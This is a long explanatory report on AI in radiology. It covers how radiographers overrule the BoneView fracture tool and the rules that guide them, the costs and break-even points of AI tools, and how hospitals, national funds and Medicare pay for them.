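Radiographers catch some of BoneView's errors but miss most, according to a study that the trust's researchers published in March 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray* reports that Kjetil Gundro Brurberg's team reviewed 1,052 emergency X-ray exams from Bærum, one of the trust's hospitals, in January 2024. The software had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. Radiographers overrode its result in 204 exams.

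| | AI was correct | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 965 | 85 |
| Radiographer overrode the AI | 176 (18%) | 28 (33%) |
| Radiographer did not override it | 789 | 57 |

The radiographers were nearly twice as likely to override a wrong result as a correct one, so they were not choosing at random. But they let two thirds of the errors through, and 86% of the results they overrode were correct. On these figures alone, radiographers would seem to do more harm than good.

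Brurberg's team reached the opposite conclusion, that radiographers using AI did better than AI alone and helped send more of the right patients home. This is probably because radiographers often overrode the AI based on what the patient needed rather than what the image showed. A radiographer might keep a patient in severe pain at the hospital even if the software correctly found no fracture. The published counts don't separate these cases from mistaken readings, so they can't show how well the radiographers interpreted images.

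The total number of errors is also uncertain. The article reports 24 false negatives and 77 false positives, which add up to 101 errors rather than 85, probably because the researchers used different totals for different analyses. The software had labelled 57% of the false positives "doubtful", so a radiologist would have looked at those while the patient waited. Only one missed fracture, in a finger, may have delayed treatment.

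Knee and lower leg X-rays made up 12% of the exams but half of the false negatives, so a short course on those injuries might prevent more mistakes than general teaching about AI. The study compared radiographers using AI with the software alone, so it doesn't show how well the same radiographers would have done without AI.

### Learning when to overrule the tool at two Danish hospitals

On the first day a Danish hospital used its AI tool, radiographers had to decide whether to overrule it. Galsgaard and Buch's *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices* draws on 24 interviews with 14 staff and 20 observation sessions of two to three hours, conducted at two hospitals in 2022 and 2023. At the first hospital, software graded arthritis on knee X-rays within 25 seconds. The radiographer then told the patient the result, and patients without arthritis had an MRI scan within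 two hours.

On that first day, the software reported arthritis in a patient's knee, and an experienced radiographer who helped manage the project disagreed. The radiographer stopped a colleague from telling the patient about the finding and asked a senior radiologist, who saw no arthritis. The patient went for an MRI scan after all.

The project team then discussed having a person check every result, but this would have removed much of the time saving. A radiologist proposed training radiographers to verify the results, then withdrew the idea because it made little sense to ask them to trust a system they had to keep checking. The team kept the original procedure, in which radiologists reviewed the images two to three weeks later, and agreed to avoid drawing attention to the error. The radiographer who had intervened later regretted it because they feared they had endangered a project that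 could save resources.

This outcome is worrying because the radiographer was right about the image and protected the patient from a wrong result. One error is weak evidence about the software's accuracy, but staff may hesitate to report the next one if they learn that objections are unwelcome.

One radiographer, who had understood that the software read images as well as a senior radiologist, began taking an extra look at each X-ray. This was not part of the job and took more time, but the radiographer found it interesting, and asked a senior colleague when they strongly disagreed with the software. Staff also didn't know what to do when the software marked something unrelated to arthritis, or whether to tell patients that "we", the radiologists or the AI had made the diagnosis. In the project manager's view, radiographers "definitely make the decision" about what happens next but do not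 assess the images. In practice, it is hard to make that decision responsibly without assessing the images to some extent.

At the second hospital, radiologists used AI in breast screening, where it replaced the first of two readers for low-risk mammograms. They had the training and authority to overrule it, but it still influenced them. One radiologist found it easy to reject a low-risk score, yet recalled more women when the score was in the middle range, even after finding nothing suspicious on the images. The second reader was supposed to work without knowing the first reader's opinion, but when the screen listed the AI as first reader, the radiologist knew that it had rated the case low-risk.

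Another radiologist found that two colleagues had missed a large tumour in an area the AI had marked. They had recalled the woman only because of something else in the same breast. This radiologist now rechecks the AI's marks and spends much longer on each image. One radiologist often ignored the software because it slowed the work down, while another considered it much safer than junior radiologists.

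Radiographers and radiologists both learned through individual cases, and both often spent more time checking. The main difference was that a radiologist could settle a disagreement alone or with another radiologist, while a radiographer usually had to find someone with more authority. Galsgaard and Buch also report that staff in both groups came to take pride in their new skills and the faster service. Their study covers only the early stage of each project, so it can't show whether the extra checking decreased as staff gained experience.

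### Putting radiographers' authority in writing

Some Norwegian hospitals have since written down what radiographers may decide. *Akutt røntgenundersøkelse. Arbeidsflyt og pasientlogistikk med kunstig intelligens* (2026), a guideline from the hospital trust Sykehuset i Vestfold, covers the same fracture tool. Radiographers normally send patients with a negative result home, unless they suspect a fracture themselves or think the patient needs a doctor. Children with a possible elbow fracture and patients with a possible fracture of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, must go to the injury clinic or emergency department whatever the software finds.

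The guideline also lists the software's known weaknesses, such as missing some obvious fractures and mistaking old fractures for new ones. Radiographers must record any disagreement with the AI, and radiologists collect its errors in a separate list that named staff check regularly. These rules would have helped the Danish radiographers, who had no clear instructions for handling disagreements.

However, written rules do not replace training. Radiographers in Vestfold must thoroughly assess both the image and the AI result before sending a patient on. This is close to what a reporting radiographer does, although a radiologist or reporting radiographer still writes the report. Patients with a doubtful result generally go to the injury clinic during the day, but between 9 pm and 8 am they go home. The radiographer's own assessment of the image therefore matters most when the fewest colleagues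 are available to help.

Bergen's hospital trust, Helse Bergen, gives radiographers a narrower role in its mobile X-ray service, which visits nursing homes. Under its *Arbeidsflyt for bruk av Boneview KI beslutningsstøtte for skjelettundersøkelser ved mobil røntgentjeneste* (2026), the radiographer passes the AI result to the patient's doctor, who decides what to do with it. But the trust planned a project from August 2026 in which radiographers would treat simple injuries on the spot after a hospital doctor had viewed the images and chosen the treatment. This could spare frail patients a trip to hospital, but it would also give radiographers a task that has little to do with imaging. The trust was still working out the criteria when it issued the procedure in June.

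### What radiographers ask for, and the answers they get

Radiographers' organisations have asked for a say in AI since before most of these tools arrived. In a 2020 statement, the international and European radiographers' societies said the profession must play an active part in planning, developing and validating AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographers*. They also wanted education for both current staff and students. A year later, the UK's Society of Radiographers, a professional body and trade union, said radiographers "must be involved in the co-construction and development of AI", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *SoR releases radiography AI guidance*. Vestre Viken bought its tool between 2020 and 2022, so these demands were already public when it left its radiographers out.

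Employers accept the need for training in principle. *Bærekraftig radiologi på Vestlandet*, a report by western Norway's regional health authority, Helse Vest, recommends that staff do the tasks for which they have education or training, and that technology relieve them of work. If hospitals applied this to fracture tools, they would have to teach radiographers to assess X-rays before asking them to send patients home. Helse Sør-Øst, the authority responsible for Vestre Viken, is less specific. Its *Regional fagplan i bildediagnostikk* (2025) calls AI absolutely necessary to meet future demand, but leaves the new division of tasks to be analysed once better activity data are available.

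Not every radiographer needs to train for a full reporting qualification. A hospital that tests the software on its own past images, as Vestre Viken did, could use some of the same images to test its radiographers. The radiographers would see which fractures they tend to miss, and managers would learn whether the radiographers were ready to overrule the tool. This would require paid time away from the scanner, which is difficult in a department already short of staff.

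Radiologists' support depends largely on who makes the final assessment. Some Norwegian radiologists had opposed reporting radiographers, who write reports themselves, but those at Vestre Viken supported the new workflow because they still assessed every image. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, a joint statement with the Society of Radiographers and the medical physicists' institute, says AI must enhance clinical expertise rather than replace it, and calls for clear regulation and a properly trained and funded workforce. The two professions may find it harder to agree if hospitals propose letting radiographers discharge patients without a radiologist reading the images later.

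The unions have argued for higher pay in general, not specifically for AI work. In its *Evidence to the NHS Pay Review Body*, the Society of Radiographers asked for a significant rise for 2026–27 and easier career progression. NHS staff received 3.3% from April 2026, slightly below inflation at the time, and the Society objected that its members' pay had already fallen by about a quarter relative to average pay in the rest of the economy. A general rise also gives nothing extra to radiographers who decide which patients go home. Moving NHS radiographers with AI duties to a higher pay band, such as reporting radiographers usually have, would address this more directly, but the employer would first have to recognise those duties as part of the job.

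## What does an AI tool cost a hospital?

Hospitals pay for an AI tool through a contract with the supplier and through their own staff's time, which they seldom record in full. Suppliers rarely publish prices, so the total is hard for outsiders to work out. Evaluators of England's AI Diagnostic Fund found that overall costs were lower with AI, but the gain in patients' health was negligible and some costs were missing from the data. At a single hospital, the effect on costs depends mostly on how many scans the tool analyses and whether the time it saves reduces spending.

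### The costs from tender to replacement

A hospital starts spending before it has any software. Clinicians, IT specialists and managers all have to give time to the tender.

The next cost is the licence. Ramsay and colleagues report that suppliers in the Fund charged for set-up and a fixed operating cost per scan, based on past annual activity. The contracts also covered maintenance, technical support and cloud subscriptions, but not any extra hardware or software that a trust needed to connect the tool to its PACS and RIS. A hospital that wants to store its images on site also has to buy servers.

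Local validation takes specialists' time. Vestre Viken tested its fracture tool on about 1,900 past images. Checking the results at one minute each would take a radiologist about 32 hours, a small expense compared with the cost of a contract for a tool that doesn't work locally. Specialist staff also have to prepare the safety documents.

Hospitals have to release clinicians from their normal duties for training, and Ramsay and colleagues found no additional funding for this. Some networks trained a few "superusers" to teach their colleagues but did not set aside time for the teaching.

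Monitoring continues for as long as the tool is in use, and checking every disagreement between the software and the radiologist could be expensive. In LungIMPACT, the randomised trial of chest X-ray prioritisation, Woznitza and colleagues found that the AI and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Expert reviewers found something that needed action in 6,750 of these. At one minute each, reviewing all the disagreements would take 471 hours. A hospital could check a sample instead, but it would miss some patients who needed action.

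At renewal, the hospital may have to pay more or replace the tool. One trust in the Fund had to stop using its software because the supplier went bankrupt, according to the Nuffield Trust interview with the evaluators. Replacing a tool means paying again for integration, validation and training.

### Why published prices are a poor guide

Ramsay and colleagues could use the Fund's prices only as totals for each type of scan, because the individual prices were commercially sensitive. The Fund's average of about £320,000 per trust was a share of a budget, not the price of a tool. A national assessment by Colquitt, Jordan and colleagues (2024), *Artificial intelligence software for analysing chest X-ray images*, relied on costs and pricing models that five companies supplied.

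Some older prices are public. *The cost of AI in radiology*, a European Society of Radiology article from about 2020, gives a starting subscription of €5,000 for cloud software that analyses brain scans, including installation and support. It also describes a much more expensive arrangement, with €40,000 for a server, at least €20,000 for other hardware and €20,000 for an annual software licence. The article rounds the total up to "roughly €100k", although the items add up to at least €80,000.

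These figures are out of date, and most come from company executives. The expensive server was meant for hospitals that train software on their own data, so a hospital that only runs a finished product would probably need less computing power.

### Paying by scan, by year or through a platform

A hospital pays a fixed amount each year under an annual licence, while its bill under pay-per-scan pricing depends on how many scans the tool analyses. At the invented prices below, the two options cost the same at 40,000 scans a year.

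| Scans a year | €80,000 annual licence: cost per scan | €2 per scan: annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | €2.67 | €60,000 |
| 40,000 | €2.00 | €80,000 |
| 50,000 | €1.60 | €100,000 |

With an annual licence, the hospital bears the risk that scan volumes fall or that radiologists ignore the tool. Pay-per-scan pricing moves that risk to the supplier, but the hospital pays more if demand grows. At 8% growth a year, an annual bill that starts at €80,000 would reach about €109,000 in the fifth year.

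Isabel Molwitz, a Hamburg radiologist who has reviewed the economic evidence, advises hospitals to seek fixed prices, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* (2026). Fixed prices make sense for a department that has growing demand and already knows its staff will use the tool. During a trial, pay-per-scan may be safer, because the hospital loses less if the tool turns out to be unhelpful. The Fund's arrangement, which bases prices on past activity, falls between the two, and its effect on the budget depends on the contract's terms for extra scans.

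A platform hosts several tools through one connection to the hospital's systems. The hospital pays for the platform as well as the tools, so a platform makes most sense for a hospital that uses several. A €60,000 annual platform fee adds €1.50 per analysis if one tool performs 40,000 analyses a year, but about 38 cents if four tools each perform that many. Ramsay and colleagues suggest that sharing platform costs in this way could make AI more cost-effective. But if the hospital drops three of the tools, it pays the whole fee for the one that remains.

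Building a platform is also expensive. The university hospital in Utrecht, the Netherlands, spent three years building one that can run software from any company. According to ESR, the project took €150,000 of the hospital's money, a €650,000 university grant and many unpaid hours.

The length of the contract can also affect what a hospital pays. Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, predicts in the RSNA article that triage and basic detection will become standard features of PACS and reporting software. If he is right, a hospital with a long contract could be paying separately for something its PACS already does. But some hospitals may need more than a year to benefit from a tool, so a longer contract with a right to leave early could be better than a very short one.

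### How much time does the tool have to save?

Suppose a tool costs €80,000 a year and analyses 40,000 scans, or €2 a scan. If an hour of a radiologist's time costs the hospital €100, then €2 pays for 72 seconds. The general formula is:

seconds to save per scan = 3,600 × annual cost ÷ (scans per year × cost of an hour)

Saving 72 seconds on each of 40,000 scans a year adds up to 800 hours, roughly half of a full-time job. With 20,000 scans, the tool would have to save 144 seconds on each to free up the same time.

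The 72 seconds is a net saving, so if checking the AI's output takes 16 seconds a scan, as in the earlier invented example of a CT tool, the rest of the work has to become 88 seconds faster. If the hospital also spends €60,000 on integration, validation and training and keeps the tool for three years, the annual cost rises to €100,000 and the break-even point to 90 seconds.

Few tools have good evidence of a saving this large in routine work. At Northwestern University, report-drafting software saved 29 seconds per X-ray study, worth about 80 cents at €100 an hour. At one Beijing hospital, radiologists were by the second year drafting chest CT reports 2.66 minutes faster than expected, a saving worth about €4.40. A €2 tool would pay for itself at the Beijing hospital but not at Northwestern.

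Most hospitals would also struggle to check whether they had reached the target. Ramsay and colleagues found that imaging systems record when a radiologist finishes a report but not when they started it. Trusts in the Fund estimated the time per report by surveying their departments, and these surveys are unlikely to detect a difference of 72 seconds reliably.

### When do saved minutes become money?

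A hospital pays a salaried radiologist the same whether reading a scan takes five minutes or four. The time an AI tool saves reduces spending only if the hospital pays for fewer hours, for example by cutting overtime or leaving a post empty, or if it sends fewer scans to outside companies. If radiologists use the time to read more scans, the hospital gets more work for the same salary.

Sending fewer scans to outside companies for reading is probably the easiest saving to verify, because the hospital receives invoices for that work. If an outside company charged €25 a scan, a hospital would need to keep 3,200 scans a year in-house to cover the cost of an €80,000 tool. Phillips, of the imaging AI company Harrison.ai, describes an attempt to keep scans in-house at Doncaster and Bassetlaw, an English hospital trust. The company's software helps identify which overnight and weekend brain scans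 can safely wait for the trust's own radiologists in the morning.

The trust saves money this way only if its radiologists have time for those scans. At ten minutes each, 3,200 scans would take 533 hours. If the radiologists have no spare time, the trust may have to send other scans out instead. A missed haemorrhage could also lead to a costly legal claim.

Reading more scans earns a hospital money if it is paid for each one. A hospital with a fixed budget gets shorter waiting lists, which may be worth more to patients than a financial saving. It may also need more IT support and office space for the extra reporting. Some of the additional findings will lead to further scans. Hospitals in the Fund could adjust how readily the software flagged an X-ray as abnormal, partly to control demand for follow-up imaging. With a lower threshold, the software detects more disease, but spending on CT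 can increase.

A tool that saves no time can also be worth buying, for example if it helps find cancers earlier. The break-even calculation leaves out that benefit because it counts only radiologists' minutes.

### Lower costs in the Fund, but almost no health gain

Health economists often measure benefits to patients in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) so that they can compare them with costs. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in poorer health counts for less, so two years at a quality of 0.7 make 1.4 QALYs. If a new service costs more than the old one and produces more QALYs, economists divide the extra cost by the extra QALYs and judge whether the cost per QALY is reasonable. They don't need to make that judgement when the new service costs less and produces more QALYs.

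The Fund's evaluators found that overall costs were lower and health outcomes were better than in the period just before deployment. Kevin Herbert, one of the evaluators, called this "an almost ideal situation" in the Nuffield Trust interview. But he stressed that the gain in QALYs was negligible, although the direction of the results was consistent across the analyses.

With such a small gain, minor errors in the costs can change the conclusion. As an invented example, suppose AI saves £1 per patient and adds 0.0001 QALYs, equivalent to about 53 minutes in full health. If the evaluators had overlooked £3 of costs per patient, AI would cost £2 more, or £20,000 for each QALY gained. If they had overlooked £6, the figure would be £50,000. The implementation costs that trusts reported did have notable gaps, because the evaluators collected the data retrospectively.

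The before-and-after comparison is another weakness. In the first phase of the evaluation, Ramsay and colleagues found that some networks were also reorganising their reporting or introducing new IT. Some of these changes were reducing backlogs and waits before the AI arrived.

Herbert described implementation costs as quite modest for a radiology department, but some of the staff who managed the projects had to leave their usual duties completely, and in some cases their inexperience delayed the launch. When a radiologist manages a project, the accounts may show little extra spending, but patients wait longer if nobody covers that radiologist's scans.

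SHTG (2024), which assesses health technologies for Scotland's NHS, looked at changes at NHS Grampian and found that AI-assisted reading of chest X-rays cost more than the usual pathway. It concluded that AI could shorten the wait for a CT scan, but that the evidence on whether it led to earlier treatment was inconclusive. Phillips reports that the share of Grampian's patients diagnosed and treated within the 62-day target rose from 52% to 100%. Both accounts could be accurate, because Grampian may have paid more for a faster service. But it changed its pathway as well as its software, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI.

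### Why a national case seldom fits one hospital

Speakers at the Royal College of Radiologists' Global AI Conference in 2026 argued that hospitals still lack reliable ways to show that AI is worth its price. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*, Anna Barnes, director of medical physics at Guy's and St Thomas' in London, said that the case for NICE differs from the case for a hospital's finance director. NICE considers QALYs and value to the whole health system, while the finance director needs to know which budget will pay for the tool and which will save money.

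Barnes has found that trusts organise their care so differently that a national cost model rarely works at more than one hospital. For example, software that lets night-time scans wait until morning could save money at a hospital that pays an outside company for each scan. The same software, with the same accuracy, would save nothing at a hospital that employs a radiologist overnight and still needs one for emergencies.

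"You have to know how much you cost now," Barnes said. Many hospitals don't know this in enough detail, and they can't easily get the answer from elsewhere. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a UK charity, pointed out that local evaluations vary widely in quality and are rarely published. A full trial takes years, and the supplier may have changed the software by the time it ends.

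A national business case can still help if hospitals can adapt it. For instance, NICE could provide a spreadsheet in which each hospital enters its own scan volumes, staff costs and outside reading fees. This would be less work than starting again at every hospital, and managers would see which assumption decides the result.

### What reviews of the economic studies found

Lucy Gregory, a health economist at the consultancy Hardian Health, told the conference about a review of 31 economic studies of AI in radiology. Nearly all found their tool cost-effective, but fewer than half included the cost of adopting it. Only two met a higher standard of evidence, and only one followed patients long term, for a median of 8.8 years.

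The European Commission funded the review, according to AuntMinnieEurope. *The Health Economic Case for AI in Radiology*, a related conference abstract by Gregory, Zanca and colleagues, has four authors, three from Hardian Health and one from the Commission. The reviewers also recorded who funded each study, according to Hardian Health's *What is the best way of assessing the economic value of AI*.

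Funding matters here because manufacturers benefit from favourable results. Hardian Health, a consultancy with a commercial interest in promoting economic studies, tells manufacturers that such evidence can give them a competitive edge. It cites the $270 million sale of Gleamer, the maker of BoneView, whose published economic evidence set it apart from competitors. But the consultancy's staff had little to gain from finding that most existing studies were poorly reported, so that criticism is fairly credible.

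Gregory suggests measuring the cost per correct diagnosis instead of the cost per QALY, since this doesn't require years of follow-up. If a tool costs €2 per X-ray and finds five extra fractures in every 1,000 X-rays, each extra fracture found costs €400. But this measure is easier to misread, because a cracked finger and a lung cancer would each count as one diagnosis. In LungIMPACT, faster X-ray reports did not lead to earlier cancer diagnoses, so a measure based only on image findings could miss the most important part of the result.

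Other reviewers have found similar gaps. Molwitz and colleagues started with 1,879 AI studies spanning nearly 15 years, and only about 1% measured economic outcomes and met their other criteria. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) covers 19 studies from across health care. Many of these studies reported savings or good value, but they often left out infrastructure and indirect costs, so the benefits may be overstated.

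Molwitz thinks AI is most likely to pay for itself where it handles large volumes, replaces scarce staff time or avoids follow-up scans. In Swedish breast screening, for example, AI removed nearly half of the readings. She also sees a clear economic benefit in software that shortens MRI scans, because the hospital can examine more patients with the same scanner. Siegel expects the quickest returns from software that summarises old reports or drafts routine ones. Tools that only mark abnormalities have a weaker financial case, unless earlier detection prevents expensive treatment.

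## Who pays for the tool, and who benefits?

The department that pays for an AI tool is often not the one that gains most from it. At Vestre Viken, the Norwegian trust where radiographers use AI to help decide who can go home, the imaging department paid for the software, while the emergency department and patients got most of the benefit. A hospital can share the cost between departments, but some benefits occur outside the hospital. National funds and insurers can pay for tools with these wider benefits, though they may also pay for software that does patients little good. Medicare, the US public insurer, now pays extra for a CT triage tool whose maker did not have to prove that it improves care.

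### Vestre Viken's costs and gains

Severinsen and colleagues report that Vestre Viken's imaging department paid to buy and introduce the fracture tool BoneView but saved little time or money itself. The emergency department saw fewer patients, and many patients went home sooner. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research calls this mismatch between who pays and who benefits a classic problem and warns that it can distort decisions about which projects to fund.

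A hypothetical ledger shows how the purchase affects each budget. It assumes that the tool costs the imaging department €80,000 a year and that each avoided emergency consultation is worth €30. It also uses the trust's own estimate of 15 avoided consultations a day for the first months with the tool.

| Budget | Spends | Gains | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | €80,000 | €0 | −€80,000 |
| Emergency department | €0 | €164,000 | +€164,000 |
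| Whole hospital | €80,000 | €164,000 | +€84,000 |

The hospital gains overall, but a head of imaging who is responsible only for the first row has good reason to cancel the contract. The hospital would break even at just over seven avoided consultations a day, so it would still gain slightly if the real number were half the trust's estimate.

The imaging department could lose more than the ledger shows. If each of 26,000 patients a year took two more minutes of a radiographer's time, at €40 an hour, the department's costs would rise by about €35,000 and the hospital's gain would fall to about €50,000. The ledger also leaves out patients' shorter waits, because no hospital budget covers patients' time.

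Severinsen and colleagues recommend judging the investment by its effect on the whole organisation. They also expect some benefits for imaging later. In the meantime, the emergency department could contribute to the cost. Even if it paid the full €80,000, its €164,000 benefit would leave it €84,000 better off on paper. Its manager will probably agree only if the €164,000 is money the department can spend.

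### When an avoided consultation saves money

Saving doctors' time in the emergency department often doesn't save money. Fifteen fewer consultations a day across Vestre Viken's five sites is three per site. At ten minutes each, that frees half an hour of a doctor's time per site, which is too little to remove a shift. The department saves cash only if it pays less overtime or hires fewer temporary doctors. Otherwise, its doctors see the remaining patients sooner, which is a benefit but leaves no money to transfer to imaging.

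Whether the hospital saves money also depends on how it is paid. A hospital with a fixed budget loses no income when a patient skips a consultation. But if an insurer paid the hospital €50 per consultation, the hospital would lose about €274,000 a year in income, more than the €164,000 it saves, and would still have to pay for the software. The insurer would save the €274,000, even though the hospital bought the tool.

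### Department, hospital or national fund

A radiology department that pays for AI tools from its own budget has a reason to choose them carefully. But it will tend to prefer tools that save its own staff time, such as software that drafts reports, over tools that mainly help the emergency department.

If the whole hospital pays for an AI tool, managers can count gains wherever they occur. The university hospital in Utrecht, for example, paid part of the cost of its AI platform itself. Under hospital-wide funding, the software has to compete with new beds and scanners for money, which is a useful test of its value. However, the imaging department may ask for more tools than it needs if it doesn't pay for them.

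Hospitals can also share the cost of a purchase. Vestre Viken's tender gave the other health trusts in its region the option to buy the same AI platform. This could spare them a long tender of their own, but each would still have to decide how to split the cost between its departments.

In England's tax-funded system, the AI Diagnostic Fund avoided arguments between departments by paying for the software centrally. But a trust that gets software at little cost has less reason to ask whether it would have bought it. When the central money ends, the trust has to find other funding or stop using the software.

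Trusts may find it hard to justify keeping the tool. The Fund's health gain was negligible and many trusts could not measure the effects locally, so a finance director would face a new bill without knowing whether the tool would save money. But if a trust switches the tool off, staff have to change their routines again.

The £20 million that the government announced in June 2026 may postpone the decision for some trusts. Shared equally among roughly 130 acute trusts, it would give each about £150,000, less than half the first-round average of £320,000. Trusts that have already connected the software may need less, although they still have to pay for licences and support every year. Administrators of a national fund could reduce the problem by asking each trust before the launch which budget will cover the bill when the funding ends, and what result would justify paying it.

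### How Medicare pays for an AI analysis

Medicare is the US public insurer for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it and sets its payment rates. Hospitals and clinics bill for most outpatient services with codes that the American Medical Association maintains, and a new AI analysis usually needs one of these codes before an insurer will pay for it separately.

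A Category III code is a temporary code for a new service. It lets insurers and researchers track how often clinicians provide the service, but Medicare's fee schedule for doctors sets no standard rate for it. Medicare's regional contractors can decide whether to pay, and CMS sometimes sets a rate for hospital outpatients. A Category I code is for an established service that many clinicians provide and that published evidence supports. CMS normally sets a national rate for it. Moving from Category III to Category I therefore makes income much more predictable for the vendor and the hospital, although private insurers can still refuse to pay.

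AI analysis of coronary plaque, the fatty deposits in the heart's arteries, now has a Category I code. The software measures and classifies the plaque on a CT scan. For 2026, Medicare set a rate of just over $1,000 for an analysis in a doctor's office or imaging centre, according to AuntMinnie's *CMS finalizes Medicare reimbursement for Caristo's coronary plaque analysis*. The American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025) gives a rate of $950.50 for hospital outpatients.

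The provider receives this money and pays the software company out of it. When CMS proposed the office rate, it included a vendor's fee of $1,500 per patient in the costs, according to AAPC's *Tech & Innovation in Healthcare*, a publication for medical coders. A hospital that paid $1,500 and received $950.50 would lose about $550 on each patient, so vendors presumably have to charge hospitals less. Using the vendor's fee to set the rate gives companies a reason to keep their official prices high.

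Patients may pay part of the bill too. Medicare patients generally pay 20% of the cost of outpatient care, which would be about $190 at the hospital rate, unless other insurance covers it.

### The add-on for a CT triage tool

For inpatients, Medicare pays the hospital a single amount for the whole stay, based mainly on the patient's diagnosis and the severity of the illness. The cost of using AI on a scan normally comes out of that amount, so the hospital has a reason to buy software that shortens stays or saves staff time, but not software that only makes the stay more expensive.

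Medicare makes an exception for some new technologies by paying a temporary add-on, usually for two or three years. One such add-on began on 1 October 2026 for Aidoc's CARE Multi-Triage CT Body, software that flags suspected urgent findings on CT scans of the body. The maximum is $137.53 per case, or 65% of the technology's average cost, according to *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* (2026). This implies an average cost of about $212, so a typical hospital must pay at least $74 per case itself.

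Hospitals will receive less than the maximum payment for many eligible patients. Medicare pays 65% of the technology's cost or 65% of the amount by which the cost of the stay exceeds the standard payment, whichever is lower. The example below assumes a standard payment of $10,000.

| Cost of the stay | Excess over the standard payment | Add-on |
|---|---|---|
| $9,900 | None | $0 |
| $10,100 | $100 | $65.00 |
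| $10,500 | $500 | $137.53 |

The add-on also covers only inpatients in Medicare's fee-for-service plans (Hall, 2026, *CT Triage Software Garners NTAP Reimbursement from CMS for Inpatient Medicare Beneficiaries*). A hospital receives no add-on for an emergency patient who has a CT scan and goes home, or for a younger patient with private insurance. A hospital that runs the software on everyone would receive the add-on for only some of its scans.

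CMS acknowledges that the cost per case of subscription software is hard to calculate. Suppose two hospitals each pay $200,000 a year. If one uses the software for 1,000 cases and the other for 4,000, their costs per case are $200 and $50. An add-on of up to $130, which is 65% of the first hospital's cost, could pay the second more than twice what it spent on each eligible case. A hospital with a fixed subscription would also have a financial reason to use the software on as many eligible patients as possible, because extra cases cost it almost nothing.

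The approval is little evidence that the tool helps patients. CMS granted the add-on through an "alternative pathway" for devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has designated as breakthroughs. Companies using this pathway had to show that the technology was costly, but not that it substantially improved care. Aidoc reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 98% for 11 of the findings the software looks for. These are good figures, but they measure how accurately the software detects those findings, not what happens to patients afterwards.

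CMS has now closed this pathway out of concern that it required too little evaluation. The California Hospital Association (2026) also describes the old pathway as requiring evidence only of cost. From fiscal year 2028, every applicant must show a substantial clinical improvement. The change came too late to apply to Aidoc's tool. It will probably make add-ons harder for AI companies to get, but a hospital could then treat an add-on as some evidence that a tool works.

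CMS's *Final Payment Rules* estimates that inpatient add-on payments for all new medical technologies will rise by about $779 million in fiscal year 2027. AI is only a part of this programme.

### Medicare's outpatient proposals

Until recently, CMS set outpatient payments for AI largely one product at a time. *CY2026 HOPPS Final Rule Preliminary Summary* notes that CMS's 2026 rules still had no comprehensive policy for paying for such software. In July 2026, CMS proposed an interim policy and a new name, "Software as a Medical Service", according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* (2026). The category covers software that analyses patient data to produce results such as a diagnosis or a risk score.

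CMS proposed to place these AI services temporarily in payment groups for new technology and to keep paying for them separately. According to the policy blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), CMS is still deciding where such software belongs in its payment system. It could include the payment in what it pays for another service, such as the scan, and a hospital would then earn nothing extra for using the AI.

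The same blog contrasts this with a Medicare scheme for chronic disease, in which providers receive less if they miss agreed outcome targets. A similar rule would be harder to apply to imaging. In LungIMPACT, the randomised trial of chest X-ray prioritisation, faster reports did not lead to faster diagnoses, mainly because of delays later in the pathway. A payer that withheld money from the imaging department over late diagnoses would penalise it for a shortage of CT and clinic appointments.

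Muoio (2026) reports in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* that CMS finalised the wider outpatient rule for 2027 in early November. The July plans for software were only proposals, so hospitals should not base their 2027 budgets on them.

### What a Dutch workshop proposed

Dutch stakeholders suggested that evidence should come before payment. *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* (Schilder, Keyser and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-hour meeting in June 2024 at which 17 people imagined radiology in 2040. They included radiologists, laboratory technicians, patient representatives and company employees.

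In one scenario, AI works alongside the radiologist. Independent studies first show that the software adds value, then doctors include it in their guidelines and insurers start to pay for it. Hospitals could buy it on a pay-per-view basis. For large screening programmes, participants thought that the government might provide funding and that software companies could charge by subscription or by use.

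The participants expected companies to estimate the economic value of their products before hospitals deployed them. Independent researchers would then check whether the products had delivered that value, because companies have an interest in a good result. The participants also wanted several suppliers to compete, to keep prices down and avoid a monopoly.

The order they proposed would protect insurers from paying for ineffective software, but somebody would have to fund its use during the studies. If hospitals paid, the problem at Vestre Viken would return for at least a few years. If companies paid, small ones might not be able to afford the studies.

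Some participants also wanted part of the profits to return to society, because companies develop these products with patients' data. Schilder and colleagues suggest that competition could lower prices and encourage companies to reinvest in better products. But neither lower prices nor reinvestment would guarantee a return to the patients who supplied the data. A public body could instead negotiate a discount or a share of sales when it gives a company access to images.

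The workshop was meant to generate ideas, not to measure Dutch opinion. The participant list includes nobody from a health insurer, although insurers would pay much of the cost. The researchers also asked participants to assume that hospitals had already adopted AI, so the group did not have to explain how a hospital would pay for it next year.

Insurers might have objected that they could pay for an AI tool and not get the savings. Finding disease earlier could save money on treatment years later, but Dutch patients can change insurer every year, so the company that paid may no longer cover them. The participants themselves expected AI to produce more incidental findings, which would lead to more scans and consultations. They also worried that insurers might want to see predictions of future illness and use them to set premiums.

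### When patients pay for AI themselves

RadNet, a chain of American imaging centres, has offered women an AI review of their mammogram for $40. Charging patients directly means that neither the centre nor women who want the review have to wait for insurers to agree to pay.

The charge also gives the centre a reason to promote the software. If 10,000 women had a mammogram and 30% of them paid $40, the centre would collect $120,000 whether or not the software found any additional cancers.

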